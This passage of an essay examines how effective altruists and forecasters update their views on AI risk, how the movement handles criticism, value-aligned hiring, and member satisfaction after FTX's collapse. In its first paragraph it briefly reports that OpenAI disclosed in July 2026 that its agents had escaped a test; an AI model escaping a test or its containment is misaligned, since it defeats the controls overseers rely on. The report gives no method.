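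Sceptical forecasters have since raised some of their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups on its current panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both groups thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. Yet the experts still put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by then at only 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The panel answered before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test, an event close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics of 2023 had asked for. There seems to be no published follow-up with those 22 people.

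Some people who worry about AI risk publish changes to their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress, regularly updates its predicted dates for the arrival of powerful AI, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it moved them slightly earlier. Publishing these changes makes it harder for forecasters to pretend they were right all along. But a person can keep adjusting the dates without ever reconsidering whether the danger is real.

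### Do they welcome criticism?

Many effective altruists, especially those close to the rationalists, think of finding the truth as joint work. People seldom notice their own biases but are good at noticing other people's, so they need others to argue with them. On this view, when a critic goes quiet for any reason other than a better argument, such as losing a job or a friend, the whole group becomes more likely to be wrong.

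EA organisations have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their work, and the EA Forum has separate labels for criticism of the movement's causes, culture and organisations. One member who long held unorthodox views on AI remembers no one disliking them for it, and several times reached the final round for jobs writing about AI. The same member admits that effective altruists take criticism better from someone who is famous or knows the community's jargon. Some of the people interviewed in Berkeley were much more afraid to speak.

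Insiders disagree publicly about how likely AI is to kill everyone. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) calls those who put the chance above 50% a loud minority, and notes that MacAskill found the best-known book making their case disappointing. In her experience, people in AI safety who are asked about "doom" talk about specific worries, such as power grids or bioweapons. She suspects that many of the loudest privately think the risk is smaller and exaggerate it to spur people into action. If so, some of what looks like dogmatism is a campaign tactic, which has its own problems. Olvera is describing her own circles, which may be more moderate than others.

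David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written many critical essays about the movement, praised effective altruists in 2023 for funding scholarly research and letting anyone post on their forum. But he argued that they trust a few celebrities far more than ordinary members. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose record of predictions he considers poor. Thorstad also objected that much of the movement's influential writing comes from young authors without doctorates or many publications, and that any reviewers tend to share their outlook and have no power to reject the work.

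A missing doctorate is weak evidence against an argument, particularly in a field so new that few people could have one. The complaint about reviewers is stronger, because even an honest reviewer who already accepts a conclusion is less likely to notice a bad step in the argument for it. Members were reluctant in the EA Survey to defer to mainstream experts, but the survey doesn't show whether they think for themselves or defer to authorities within the movement instead.

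Many EA organisations want to hire people who are "value aligned", which roughly means that they share effective altruism's aims. Some of this is sensible, since an animal charity would gain little from an employee who thinks only humans matter. But it becomes a problem when "aligned" also means agreeing on disputed factual questions, such as how soon AI will become dangerous. An organisation that hires this way can welcome every objection its staff raise and still seldom hear the most important ones, because the people likely to raise them are less likely to be hired.

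Thorstad also argued that funders can narrow debate without meaning to. One of his examples was a contest that the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, announced in 2022. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for short arguments about AI risk that changed the fund's published estimates in either direction. Supporters could fairly call this unusually open-minded, since few foundations pay people to prove them wrong. Thorstad worried that so much money makes a topic look more important than scholars would otherwise judge it, which could be true even if the offer was open-minded. The fund collapsed with FTX before the contest closed, so nobody learned how easily its staff would have changed their minds.

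### Has criticism changed any decisions?

Prizes show that an organisation is willing to read criticism, but cases in which it then did something different are harder to find. One of the better examples comes from global health. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a small research group, pointed out that GiveWell's estimate for deworming pills assumed that the income benefits would last, when the data suggested that they shrink over time. GiveWell awarded the critics $20,000 and said that the point would probably lower its estimate and could affect future grants. The critics were insiders who accepted GiveWell's basic method of comparing charities.

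It is less clear why Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, decided to sell Wytham Abbey. Many members of the movement had attacked the purchase as extravagant, but the movement also had much less money after FTX collapsed, which would have been reason enough to sell. Holden Karnofsky's change of mind about funding AI safety was a larger reversal than either of these, and it brought him closer to the view the movement now favours.

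No major EA funder seems to have cut its spending on AI because a critic persuaded it that the risk was smaller. Perhaps the critics' arguments weren't good enough, and recent progress in AI has not helped their case. Someone could test how much criticism matters by taking the winning entries from each contest and recording what the criticised organisation did in the following year.

### After FTX

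FTX's collapse in November 2022 gave members good reason to complain about their leaders. Rethink Priorities measured satisfaction with the community soon afterwards and again in December 2023 and January 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the second survey, average satisfaction had slipped from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10. Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged and 29% had become more engaged. These figures don't show a mass exodus, though they cover only people who still answered surveys.

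Dissatisfied respondents objected to how the movement sets priorities, to weak leadership and to a lack of diversity. Among those who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction, 16% said a very important reason was too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Forty-six percent of respondents wanted the community to reform itself further.

Members seem willing to criticise the movement on an anonymous form, and many who do so remain in it. Neither survey reached people who had already left in anger, so both probably understate how unhappy people were. They also don't show whether those who disliked the focus on AI were the ones becoming less engaged. If they were, AI's ratings may have risen since 2022 partly because fewer opponents answered the surveys, and the rise would overstate how many members had been persuaded.
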